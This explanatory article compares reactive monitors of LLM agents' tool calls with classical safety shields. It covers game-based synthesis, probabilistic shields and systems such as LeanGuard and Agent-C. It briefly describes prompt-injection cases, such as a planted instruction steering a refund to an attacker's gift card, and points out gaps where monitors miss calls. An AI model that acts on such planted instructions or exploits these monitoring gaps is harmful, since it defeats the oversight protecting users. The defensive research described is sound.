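# Why reactive tool-call monitors lack the lookahead guarantees of classical shields

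## Tool calls, rules and the two kinds of safeguard

A language-model agent works on a task by calling external functions, known as tools, that do things like send an email, pay an invoice or delete a file. Many of these actions can't be undone, so developers put a safeguard between the model and its tools that allows or blocks each call. One kind of safeguard, called a shield, comes from older work in formal methods and reinforcement learning. Before the agent starts, an algorithm uses a model of the agent's environment to work out which situations still leave a safe way forward. The shield then blocks every action that could lead out of those situations. The usual safeguard for a language-model agent examines the next call, and perhaps what has happened so far, and decides only whether to allow that call. This simpler check lacks the shield's guarantee about the future, so a run can end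 in a violation even though every call passed, and a task may never get finished.

### From proposal to execution

The model itself runs nothing. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a loop that goes roughly like this:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, for instance "pay" with an order number and an amount.
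3. The application runs the tool.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model gives a final answer or the run stops for some other reason.

A safeguard acts between steps 2 and 3, when the call is still only data and has had no effect on the world. Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit describes how a developer can register a function that runs whenever the agent is about to use a tool. The function receives the tool's name and arguments and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", and it can also rewrite the arguments. One example denies every write to a file named .env, a kind of file that often holds passwords. Its only check is whether the file name in the call matches a fixed string. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* shows a slower variant, in which a support agent proposes to cancel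 order 123. The run records an interruption instead of cancelling the order, then resumes from a saved state once a person has approved or rejected the call.

A safeguard that checks tool calls before they run does not cover every call. Some tools, including web search, can run on Anthropic's own servers, and the application then usually receives the request together with its result, too late to block the call. OpenAI warns that checks on an agent's overall input and output do not run at every point of a workflow with several agents, and advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. Better engineering can close many of these gaps, but a shield still differs from a simpler check even when the safeguard checks every call in time.

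### A purchasing assistant

Suppose a company uses an agent to buy one item from a supplier. At each step the agent reserves the item, asks a manager for approval, pays, cancels the reservation, or waits. The manager answers yes or no. The agent may take these actions in any order, and each takes one step.

The company has written down two rules.

- **Rule 1.** The agent never pays without approval.
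- **Rule 2.** The agent pays for a reservation or cancels it within two steps. Waiting uses up a step.

If the agent reserves at step 5, then, it has steps 6 and 7 in which to pay or cancel.

The supplier accepts a cancellation only as the first step after the reservation, which is step 6 here. It refuses a request to cancel at step 7, so the reservation stands and the request does not count as a cancellation under Rule 2. A human buyer who had dealt with this supplier before would know about this restriction, but neither rule mentions it, so a safeguard that has only the company's two rules has no access to it.

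### Traces, rules and properties

The *environment* is everything outside the agent's control that responds to its calls. For the purchasing assistant, this is the manager, the supplier, the payment system and the clock.

A *trace* is the sequence of calls and outcomes so far. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, a paper on agents that have to follow company manuals, write it as a list that opens with the task $o_0$ and then alternates between calls and responses:

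$$h = [o_0, \alpha_1, o_1, \alpha_2, o_2, \ldots, \alpha_n, o_n].$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the $i$-th call and $o_i$ is the environment's response. The assistant might produce this short trace: buy the item; reserve, confirmed; wait, no response.

*Rules* are the written requirements that the agent's calls must obey, such as Rule 1. To reason about a rule exactly, computer scientists treat it as the set of all executions that comply with it, and they call this set a property. They distinguish safety properties from liveness properties by how a violation becomes apparent. Leslie Lamport introduced this distinction in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the now-standard definition of liveness and a matching one for safety.

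A *safety property* forbids some bad thing. The bad thing must be beyond repair and must happen at an identifiable point. Formally, let $P$ be a set of infinite executions and let $\sigma_i$ be the first $i$ states of an execution $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$\forall \sigma \notin P \;\; \exists i \;\; \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

In words, every execution that violates $P$ has a finite beginning, called a *bad prefix*, that no continuation $\beta$ can make compliant. Rule 1 is a safety property because once the assistant has paid without approval, nothing it does afterwards changes that.

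A *liveness property* demands that some good thing happen eventually. Here the condition runs over all finite beginnings $\alpha$:

$$\forall \alpha \;\; \exists \beta : \; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

A liveness property can still be satisfied whatever has happened so far. For example, if the property is "the order is eventually paid" and the assistant has gone a thousand steps without paying, it could still pay at the next step, so no finite trace violates the property on its own. Agent runs do end, however, and Alpern and Schneider treat a finished run as an infinite one that repeats its last state. Under this treatment, an assistant that finishes with the order unpaid has violated the property.

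Although Rule 2 requires the agent to do something, its deadline makes it a safety property rather than a liveness property. If two steps pass after the reservation with neither a payment nor an accepted cancellation, the trace is a bad prefix. Without "within two steps", the rule would be a liveness property, because the payment or cancellation could always come later.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The company presumably wants its assistant to make a payment, but only after an approval. That splits into the safety property "no payment happens before an approval" and the liveness property "a payment happens eventually". A safeguard that perfectly enforces the safety property may do nothing for the liveness property. For example, an assistant that waits forever without reserving anything obeys both of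 the company's rules but never buys the item.

The last term is the *no-op*, which results when the safeguard blocks a call. The step passes and the call has no effect. If the assistant proposes to pay without approval and the safeguard blocks the call, no money moves but a step is used up. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) treats a no-op as an action without external effect and deletes it from the trace before comparing the trace with the rules. Under that convention a block can never produce a bad prefix, so blocking is a safe default. This suits Rule 1 but not Rule 2, which counts steps, because a blocked call brings the deadline closer just as waiting does. The paper states explicitly that this part of the theory leaves out a block's delay and its side effects on counters.

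### Does this call break a rule, or can a violation still be avoided?

A *reactive monitor* checks only whether the next proposed tool call would break a rule, then allows or blocks it. Some monitors can also substitute a different call. The check uses the call itself and often the trace as well. For Rule 1, the monitor checks whether the call is a payment and, if so, whether the trace contains a yes from the manager. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), for example, checks every proposed call against rules written in the formal language Lean 4. A reactive monitor can also take much earlier calls into account. In one of Ray's examples, an assistant may transfer no more than a fixed sum per day to any one recipient, so the monitor must add up the day's earlier transfers. But it does not compute what could follow from the call it is about to allow.

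A *classical shield* needs a formal specification of the rules and an *environment model*, which describes the outcomes each action can have in each state. Before the agent acts, an algorithm uses both to compute the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does within the model. During the run, the shield permits only actions that keep the system inside that region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a car heading towards a cliff. The car breaks the rule "never cross the edge" only at the edge, but if it is going fast, it is too late to brake well before then. A safeguard therefore has to slow the car down while everything still looks normal. A *dead end* is a state in which no rule has been broken but from which the agent can no longer be sure of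 avoiding a violation.

Alshiekh and colleagues require only a coarse, finite model of the environment. The model must include everything the real environment might do, though it may include more. If the real environment does something the model rules out, the shield's guarantee no longer holds.

A reactive monitor checks whether a call breaks a rule, while a classical shield checks whether a violation can still be avoided after the call. An action that breaks a safety rule also leaves the winning region, so a shield built on the same rules refuses everything that a correct monitor refuses. Because it looks ahead, the shield may also refuse calls that don't themselves break a rule. This lookahead requires more information. The two rules and the trace are enough to check whether a call breaks Rule 1 or Rule 2. To check whether the assistant can still avoid a later violation, a safeguard also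 needs the supplier's cancellation terms, and it must allow for the possibility that the manager says no.

This information is hard to get for agents that deal with people, websites and other companies' systems. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to estimate how reliable an agent is, notes that a shield gives a hard guarantee but requires an environment model and a specification that can be checked against it, and that a language-model agent typically has neither. This is a little too pessimistic for an agent under written rules, since the rules are at least a starting point for a specification. The environment model is harder to obtain. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, has compatible findings. It rates monitoring during the run as the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, but finds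 that the guarantees from monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons.

### Where the word "shield" comes from

The term "shield" comes from hardware design. A complex circuit may be too large for anyone to prove that it always satisfies its critical properties. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposes attaching a small component that monitors the circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when necessary, and then as little as possible. Its example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The controller may also have to handle sensors, pedestrian buttons and the time of day, but the shield only has to enforce these three properties.

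Earlier work on runtime enforcement, notably Fred Schneider's monitors of 2000, halted a program when it was about to violate a property. Traffic lights cannot halt because they must always show something. The shield must therefore output an acceptable value immediately, without knowing future inputs, and that choice must not leave it with no acceptable output later. Bloem and colleagues met these requirements by solving a game between the system and its environment.

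Alshiekh and colleagues then applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, and added an explicit model of the environment to the construction. Their shield can be placed before the agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions, or after the agent, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The position after the agent corresponds to the point between proposing a tool call and executing it.

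Builders of safeguards for language-model agents have since borrowed the term "shield", but they do not always use the game from which classical shields are constructed. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a system that takes the proposed action, the current observation, the past interaction and a set of rules extracted from documents, then labels the action safe or unsafe and explains why. The system has a memory and represents the rules formally, but it does not compute which later states would still allow the agent to comply, so it is a reactive monitor in the sense used here. Ray classes safeguards that decide before each call as descendants of classical shields, but lists the finite environment model among the features that distinguish the classical ones. Anand and colleagues also use the term "shield", and they do use the game. Their safeguard tests whether a complete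 and compliant trace still exists after the proposed call.

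## How a shield computes the states from which safety can be kept

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield from two automata, one for the rules and one for the environment. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that changes state after each event it reads. Here each event consists of an observation of the environment and the agent's action. An algorithm combines the automata into a game between the agent and the environment, then solves it to find which actions to permit in each state. During the run, the shield only tracks the current state and looks up the permitted actions.

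### From two automata to a game

The running example in that work is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve and has to learn to do this with little energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. In linear temporal logic, where $G$ means "always" and $X$ means "at the next step", most of this specification reads

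$$G(\text{level}>0)\;\wedge\; G(\text{level}<100)\;\wedge\; G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big).$$

A fourth condition does the same for opening the valve. Standard algorithms translate such a formula into the first automaton, which has an error state for violations. The automaton's states record how recently the valve changed so that it can check the valve rule.

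The second automaton is the environment model. For the tank, it contains only the flow rates: at most 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. It omits energy consumption, which matters for the controller's task but not for safety. This automaton also has an error state, which it enters when it reads an observation the model rules out, such as the level rising by five litres in one second.

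A state of the game is a pair with one state from each automaton. In each round the environment picks an observation, the agent picks an action, and both automata read the result. The agent wins if the game stays forever in the set

$$F^{g}=(F\times Q_M)\;\cup\;(Q\times (Q_M\setminus F_M)).$$

Here $Q$ and $Q_M$ are the states of the rule automaton and the model automaton, and $F$ and $F_M$ are the same sets without the error states. A pair of states counts as safe if the agent has broken no rule or if the environment has done something the model rules out. The second condition ensures that the agent only has to win against behaviour the model allows. Without it, the environment could win every game by emptying a full tank in one second.

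### Solving the game

For the solution it helps to write $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ for the set of states that may follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The *controllable predecessors* of a set $X$ are the states with at least one action whose every outcome lies in $X$:

$$\mathrm{CPre}(X)=\{\,s \mid \exists a:\ \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\subseteq X\,\}.$$

The winning region $W$ is the largest set $X$ for which

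$$X=\mathrm{Safe}\cap\mathrm{CPre}(X).$$

Any set that satisfies this equation is a safe place to be. As *Minkowski games* (2016) argues for a much wider class of games, the agent can stay in such a set for one round and therefore forever. To find the largest one, the algorithm starts with all safe states and deletes those that turn out to be hopeless. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) uses the same loop for games described by formulas:

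```
W := Safe
repeat
    W_old := W
    W := all states s in W_old that have an action a
         with Post(s, a) contained in W_old
until W = W_old
```

The first pass deletes a state only if every action there can lead to a violation. The second pass deletes a state only if every action there can lead to a violation or to a state deleted in the first pass, so the environment can force a violation within two rounds. The same reasoning covers every later pass, so the loop deletes only states from which nobody can guarantee safety, and the set that remains at the end satisfies the equation. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) runs the calculation from the other end. It starts with the bad states, repeatedly adds states from which the environment can force the game into the states collected so far, and takes the remaining states as the winning region.

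The loop must stop, because every pass except the last deletes at least one state. As written above, it may recheck the same transitions in every pass. A faster version records which actions are still available in each state and revisits only the predecessors of deleted states. It runs in time proportional to the number of transitions, the bound that *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) gives for safety games.

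After Alshiekh and colleagues merged equivalent error states, the tank game had 602 states, and synthesis took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none out, so from 94 litres the level could reach 100. The 93-litre limit is not in the written specification but follows from combining the valve rule with the flow rates.

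### The purchasing assistant, solved

The purchasing assistant has seven states in which no violation has happened. In the table, U means "reserved, unapproved" and A means "reserved, approved", and the 2 or 1 after the letter is the number of steps left under Rule 2. Each cell lists the possible next states.

| State | Reserve | Ask | Pay | Cancel | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | U2 | idle or idle-approved | violation | idle | idle |
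| Idle-approved | A2 | idle-approved | idle-approved | idle-approved | idle-approved |
| U2 | U1 | U1 or A1 | violation | idle | U1 |
| A2 | A1 | A1 | done | idle-approved | A1 |
| U1 | violation | violation | violation | violation | violation |
| A1 | violation | violation | done | violation | violation |
| Done | done | done | done | done | done |

In this simplified model, an approval stays valid until the payment, a second reservation only uses up a step, and a cancellation or an approved payment has no effect when nothing is reserved.

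The loop starts with all seven states and deletes U1 in the first pass. In U1, paying breaks Rule 1, and every other action lets the deadline pass, including a request to cancel, which the supplier now refuses. The other six states survive because the assistant can wait when idle, cancel in U2, and pay in A2 or A1. The second pass deletes nothing, since none of these six depended on U1. The winning region is therefore every state except the violation itself and U1, the only dead end.

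In U2, only cancelling is certain to stay inside the winning region, so the shield permits nothing else. Waiting leads to U1, and so does asking the manager if the answer is no. The assistant may still reserve first, since U2 is in the winning region, but then it must cancel in the next step. To buy the item, it must ask first and reserve afterwards, an order that neither of the company's rules specifies. If the manager approves, the assistant reserves the item, reaches A2 and pays. Otherwise it has nothing reserved and no deadline to meet.

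The result changes if the company isn't sure of the supplier's terms and its model allows the supplier to refuse a cancellation at either step. The first pass again deletes U1. Cancelling in U2 could now lead to U1, so the second pass deletes U2 as well. The shield therefore intervenes one step earlier, refusing any reservation made before approval.

### What the shield guarantees

If the starting state lies in the winning region $W$ and the environment stays within the model, the shielded agent never breaks a rule. It also always has a permitted action, because every state in $W$ belongs to $\mathrm{CPre}(W)$ and so has an action that keeps the system in $W$. If the starting state lies outside $W$, no shield can give this guarantee for that model, and someone has to relax the rules or learn more about the environment.

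The shield also restricts the agent as little as possible. It follows the *most permissive winning strategy*, which permits every action that keeps the game in the winning region. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis on safeguards for autonomous systems, explains that a safety game with a winning strategy has exactly one most permissive winning strategy, which depends only on the current state. The thesis also proves that a shield built from this strategy interferes with an agent only where every other correct shield would too. The shield never interferes with an agent that already complies in every case the model allows. Liveness properties don't always have a least restrictive shield.

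What counts as "as little as possible" depends on the model. In U2, asking would be harmless if this manager approved everything, but the shield blocks it because the model allows the manager to refuse and nothing observed so far rules that out. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For every action their shield blocks, some environment consistent with the model and the history so far would leave a non-zero probability of violation after that action, whatever the agent did next.

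In simulations, the guarantee holds as the theory predicts. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained four simulated agents to cross a shared space to their targets without colliding (*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2021). Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one layout and about 14,400 times in the other, while shielded agents never collided. This is good evidence that the construction and the code are right, but weaker evidence about environments that nobody has modelled exactly, because the researchers wrote both the simulated world and its model.

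### How quickly the state space grows

The computation takes time proportional to the number of transitions, which can be very large because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of things the model must track. One purchase has seven non-violating states, so ten purchases in progress at once have up to $7^{10}$ combinations, about 282 million.

Solving each purchase separately would avoid this growth, but it isn't safe in general. Suppose the assistant can make only one call per step. It has an approved reservation with one step left and has just reserved a second item without approval. In the next step, it must both pay for the first item and cancel the second, so one of the purchases will end in a violation. Neither purchase on its own is in a dead end, and a separate shield for each would have permitted every call that led to this state.

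In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) compared the time needed to compute one joint shield for several cars with the time needed to compute separate shields. The cars drive in a line, and each must keep a safe distance from the car in front. For three cars, two of them controlled, the researchers stopped computing a joint shield after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the work done. After they cut the maximum distance from 200 to 50, the joint shield took 78 minutes, while separate shields took 3 seconds. A car can't stop the one behind from hitting it, so each separate shield has to assume that the car behind won't, and that car's own shield guarantees this. A joint shield may permit more behaviour, because it can coordinate the cars. People supplied the assumptions by hand, so the time saved depends on someone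 seeing how to divide the problem.

### Filtering the choices or correcting the call

A shield can use the same winning region whether it is placed before the agent or after it. Alshiekh and colleagues call the first kind preemptive and the second post-posed. In U2, a preemptive shield would offer the assistant only the cancellation tool. A post-posed shield would let the assistant propose a question to the manager, but would send the supplier a cancellation instead.

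Filtering requires an agent that can work with a changing list of options. Correction works with any agent, even one that doesn't know about the shield, but the shield's designer must decide what to substitute. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield runs the first permitted one. If no action on the list is permitted, the shield picks a permitted action itself.

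*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) leaves the substitute to the user and mentions a no-op as one simple choice. For the purchasing assistant, a no-op is safe in the idle states, but in U2 it has the same effect as waiting and leads into the dead end, and in A1 it breaks Rule 2 immediately. A shield that could only block calls would therefore lose its guarantee here, even with a correctly computed winning region. The shield must be able to send the cancellation or the payment itself, or at least restrict the agent to that one call and ensure the agent sends it in time.

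Both kinds of shield must stay in place after training. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a two-player version of the computer game Snake and then tested them without a shield. In most of their experiments, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely than agents trained without one, even when the shield had penalized the agent for each blocked action.

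### When the world departs from the model

If the environment does something the model rules out, the game enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", where the agent has won for good. Every action from that state leads back to it, so a shield built exactly to this construction stops restricting the agent once an observation contradicts its model. A careful implementation could raise an alarm or halt at that point, but the guarantee doesn't cover what happens next.

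Suppose the company forgets the supplier's restriction and models cancellation as possible at both steps. In the model, the assistant can then cancel from U1, so the first pass deletes nothing and the shield permits the assistant to reserve and then ask. The manager says no, so the shield now permits only cancelling, but the supplier refuses and the deadline passes. The assistant has broken Rule 2 although the shield worked as designed. This run still counts as a win in the game, because the supplier's refusal contradicted the model.

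The construction also assumes that the shield has access to the current state. If observations arrive late, the shield has to choose an action that is safe in every state the system might now be in. Cano Córdoba describes how to solve safety games with delayed observations. The standard method adds the agent's latest actions to each state, which multiplies the number of states by the number of possible action sequences over the length of the delay. Some games that the agent can win with immediate observations have no winning strategy with delayed ones.

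### Probabilistic shields

A classical shield ignores how likely each outcome is. If every action carries some small chance of a violation, the winning region is empty and no shield exists. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action, and aims for safety with high probability instead of certainty.

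Such a shield compares the risk of each action with a threshold $\delta$. In Pranger and Könighofer's version, the risk of action $a$ in state $s$ over the next $h$ steps is

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\cdot p_{\min}(s',h-1),$$

where $p_{\min}(s',h-1)$ is the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can achieve from $s'$ in the remaining steps. The shield permits actions with a risk of at most $\delta$. If there are none, it permits the least risky ones, so the agent can always act but may be acting in a state where a violation is likely.

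Suppose the manager approves nine requests out of ten. Asking in U2 has a risk of 0.1, because a refusal leads to U1, where a violation is certain. A threshold of 0.05 would block asking, and a threshold of 0.15 would permit it. But the threshold applies to each action separately, and the formula assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. An assistant that buys ten items one after another, always reserving before it asks, stays under 0.15 at every step but still has a 65% chance of at least one violation ($1-0.9^{10}$).

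*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that standard probabilistic shields don't keep the overall probability of reaching a bad state below a given bound. It also proves that no shield for probabilistic safety can both keep to such a bound and be maximally permissive, so the single best solution of the classical game has no counterpart here. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) achieves the bound alone by tracking a "safety level" along with the state and restricting the probabilities the agent may assign to its actions. It proves that any agent whose choices depend only on this extended state keeps to the bound.

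The horizon $h$ matters as much as the threshold. With $h=1$, the computed risk of asking in U2 is zero because no rule breaks in the next step, and the shield looks no further ahead than a reactive monitor. With $h=2$, the shield detects the problem. Könighofer and colleagues compute risks during the run, and only for states the agent may reach soon, which avoids solving the whole model in advance. They warn that if the horizon is too short, the agent can still reach a state where every action is risky. Their method also needs time between decisions and some way for the agent to wait until the computation finishes.

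A shield also needs a source for its probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses models that give an interval for each probability instead of a single number, and evaluates each action by the least favourable values in those intervals. This protects against imprecise probabilities, but the shield still can't account for an outcome that is missing from the model.

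### A tool that writes the model

Pranger and Könighofer blame the limited use of shields in reinforcement learning partly on the effort of writing a formal model. Their library TempestPy computes shields and connects them to common training software. A companion library, MiniGridSafe, provides small grid worlds with slippery floors and moving opponents, and automatically generates a formal model of each. The user then sets a safety property and a threshold and trains the agent as usual.

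The experiments used two worlds, with results averaged over five training runs. In the first, the agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava, and slippery tiles pushed it sideways with a probability of 0.1. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the second world, an opponent patrolled the grid. The model treated it as an adversary, as in the classical game, and the threshold was zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the opponent, which the unshielded agent never learned to do effectively.

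MiniGridSafe can generate a model from the world it defines, so the two match by construction. For any other environment, TempestPy users have to write the model and a function that translates observations into the model's states. The tool also lists every state explicitly, which limits it to small state spaces. The purchasing assistant's seven states would fit easily, but someone would still have to find out the supplier's cancellation terms and enter them.

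## What a reactive monitor checks before a tool call

A reactive monitor is much easier to set up than a shield because it requires no environment model. It needs only rules, facts to check them against, and an answer to return. Existing monitors differ mostly in which facts they use.

### Facts and answers

Some rules need data that appears in neither the call nor the trace. If a shop refunds only to the original payment method, the monitor needs a record of how the customer paid. If the agent hasn't looked that up, the monitor has to query the order database itself.

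The source of a fact also matters, because an attacker can plant a false note of the customer's approval in a tool's output and the agent may act on it. In LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues never count text from tool outputs as evidence. Trusted code reads the database, and a customer's confirmation covers only the exact action, arguments and state that the customer saw, and only once.

A monitor can block a call with or without an explanation. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, customer-service agents later met the missing requirement and got the action allowed for 5.5% of denied actions after a bare refusal, and for 9.1% when they also received the violated rule and a hint.

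The same team tried automatic rewriting on 252 calls that had been denied because of their argument values. For 88 of them, a search found an edited call and a proof that the rules permit it, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. Most of these edits directed a refund to the original payment method. The search ran only after the experiments, so no agent received a corrected call.

### Rules about a single call

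Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, applies symbolic constraints to tool calls. The aim is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. For the purchasing assistant, a constraint might permit "pay" only for amounts up to 500 euros.

Sankar and colleagues tested Progent on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated retail, airline and telecom customers under written rules. Over 1,390 runs with five models, a forbidden call took effect in 2.6% of runs with Progent and in 2.0% without any safeguard, a difference that may well be due to chance. Of the 41 forbidden calls that ran under Progent, 36 broke a rule about the order of calls or the current state of the data. Sankar and colleagues developed a competing system and scored the runs against their own rules, so the test is weak evidence about how well Progent limits privileges.

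Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, add conditions on the situation around a call. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. Their example concerns an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger fires before any transfer. If the recipient is not a family member (the exclamation mark means "not"), the agent must ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have a language model re-examine the situation. Besides calls, a change in the environment or the end of the task can trigger a rule.

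Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented unsafe execution in over 90% of cases with code-writing agents. In their tests, it also eliminated all hazardous actions by embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space, and all violations in driving scenarios. Each check took milliseconds. But the results depend on the rules. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote them, the rules prevented law-breaking in only five of eight driving scenarios.

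### Rules about order and state

Some rules concern the order of calls, such as "authenticate the customer before opening an order". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which has a language for such rules. One rule lets the agent open an order only if an earlier call found the customer by email, and the order exists and belongs to that customer. Checking this rule requires both the trace of earlier calls and the current state of the shop's database.

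Agent-C applies its rules while the language model is still writing the call:

1. It parses the unfinished text into a proposed call and fetches any database facts the rules need.
2. It adds the call to the trace and translates the rules into a logical formula.
3. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether such a formula can be true, checks whether the extended trace complies.
4. If it doesn't, Agent-C goes back and has the model write that part again, with a penalty on the rejected version.
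5. This continues until the call complies or the retries run out.

Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities of all possible next words, so with their models Agent-C regenerates whole calls instead of parts.

Kamath and colleagues evaluated Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Conformance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Open-weight models averaged 37.8% without a safeguard, 73.8% with DynaGuard (which uses a second language model as a judge), 82.3% with AgentSpec, and 100% with Agent-C. The share of tasks completed in compliance also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* on the ICLR website gives lower figures for this share, rising from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet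 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5.

The 100% refers to the formal rules, which can be looser than the written ones. In one test, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to a PayPal account. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund. Agent-C blocked it. The shop's written rule permits refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula that Kamath and colleagues print for this rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking that the card is already on the customer's account. The refund tool may catch this.

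LeanGuard does check it. In the example that opens Sankar and colleagues' paper, a planted instruction tells the agent to settle a price difference with an attacker's gift card. The monitor blocks the call because the card isn't on the account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. LeanGuard's decision depends on a context $c_t=(a_t,o_t,H_t)$, where $a_t$ is the proposed call, $o_t$ the relevant facts from the current database and $H_t$ the history. It allows the call exactly when

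$$\bigvee_{p\in\mathcal P}p(c_t)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{r\in\mathcal R}r(c_t)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{f\in\mathcal F}\neg f(c_t)\;\wedge\;\mathrm{ErrorFree}(c_t).$$

The monitor allows a call only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the evaluation finishes without errors. Missing data therefore leads to a block. Rules can refer to the history through three operators, which check whether a condition held at the previous relevant event, held at least once, or has held ever since some earlier event. Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the rule evaluator matches the rules' mathematical meaning for every possible history.

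On τ²-bench, agents without a safeguard made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data. Agents with LeanGuard made none. LeanGuard's construction guarantees this as long as the database facts are correct and every call passes through the monitor. Task success was 72.7% without LeanGuard, 70.9% when its refusals included an explanation, and 68.9% when they didn't. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant.

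Another test used DTap, a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in what the agent reads. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the test sessions let agents read data but not change it. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, legitimate success stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

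### Weighted rules

ShieldAgent gives up exact rules for broader coverage. Chen and colleagues group the rules extracted from documents by the action they concern, so a proposed deletion triggers only the rules about deletions. The system then establishes whether each relevant fact is true. Because extracted rules can be wrong or differ in importance, each rule $r$ gets a learned weight $\theta_r$. The system assigns a probability to acting and to not acting, with all other facts fixed:

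$$P\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_{r\ \text{satisfied}}\theta_r\Big),\qquad \text{allow if } P(\text{act})-P(\text{not act})\ge\epsilon.$$

Suppose the purchasing assistant has only Rule 1, with a weight of 2, and $\epsilon=0$. Without approval, paying breaks the rule and not paying satisfies it. The probability is $1/(1+e^2)\approx 0.12$ for paying and $0.88$ for not paying, so the monitor blocks the payment. With approval, both options satisfy the rule, so the difference between their probabilities is zero and the payment passes. With several rules, a call that breaks one may still pass because the rules it satisfies can outweigh the one it breaks.

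On Chen and colleagues' own benchmark of web-agent runs, ShieldAgent's verdicts were correct about 91% of the time, with false alarms on 4.8% of safe runs. When a web agent received its advice while working, the share of successful tasks that followed the rules rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on the software platform GitLab and from 67.9% to 80.5% on a map site. About half of the successful GitLab tasks still broke a rule.

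### Remembering the past is not modelling the future

Agent-C can enforce "authenticate before access" exactly, because everything the rule depends on has already happened when the agent proposes to open the order. Although its solver can search through enormous numbers of possibilities, the formula covers only the trace so far and the proposed call. Agent-C doesn't compute what the customer, the database or another system may do next, and a longer memory wouldn't change that. If, in state U2, the purchasing assistant proposes to ask the manager, even a complete record of the run doesn't show that a refusal would leave no way to comply.

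The other monitors have the same limit. Wang and colleagues define AgentSpec's task as judging the planned action together with the steps taken so far. One of their conditions for self-driving cars comes close to lookahead. It tests whether an obstacle is within a given distance. If the rule writer derives that distance from the car's braking performance, they have done part of a shield's calculation by hand, and the monitor only compares the obstacle's distance with that threshold.

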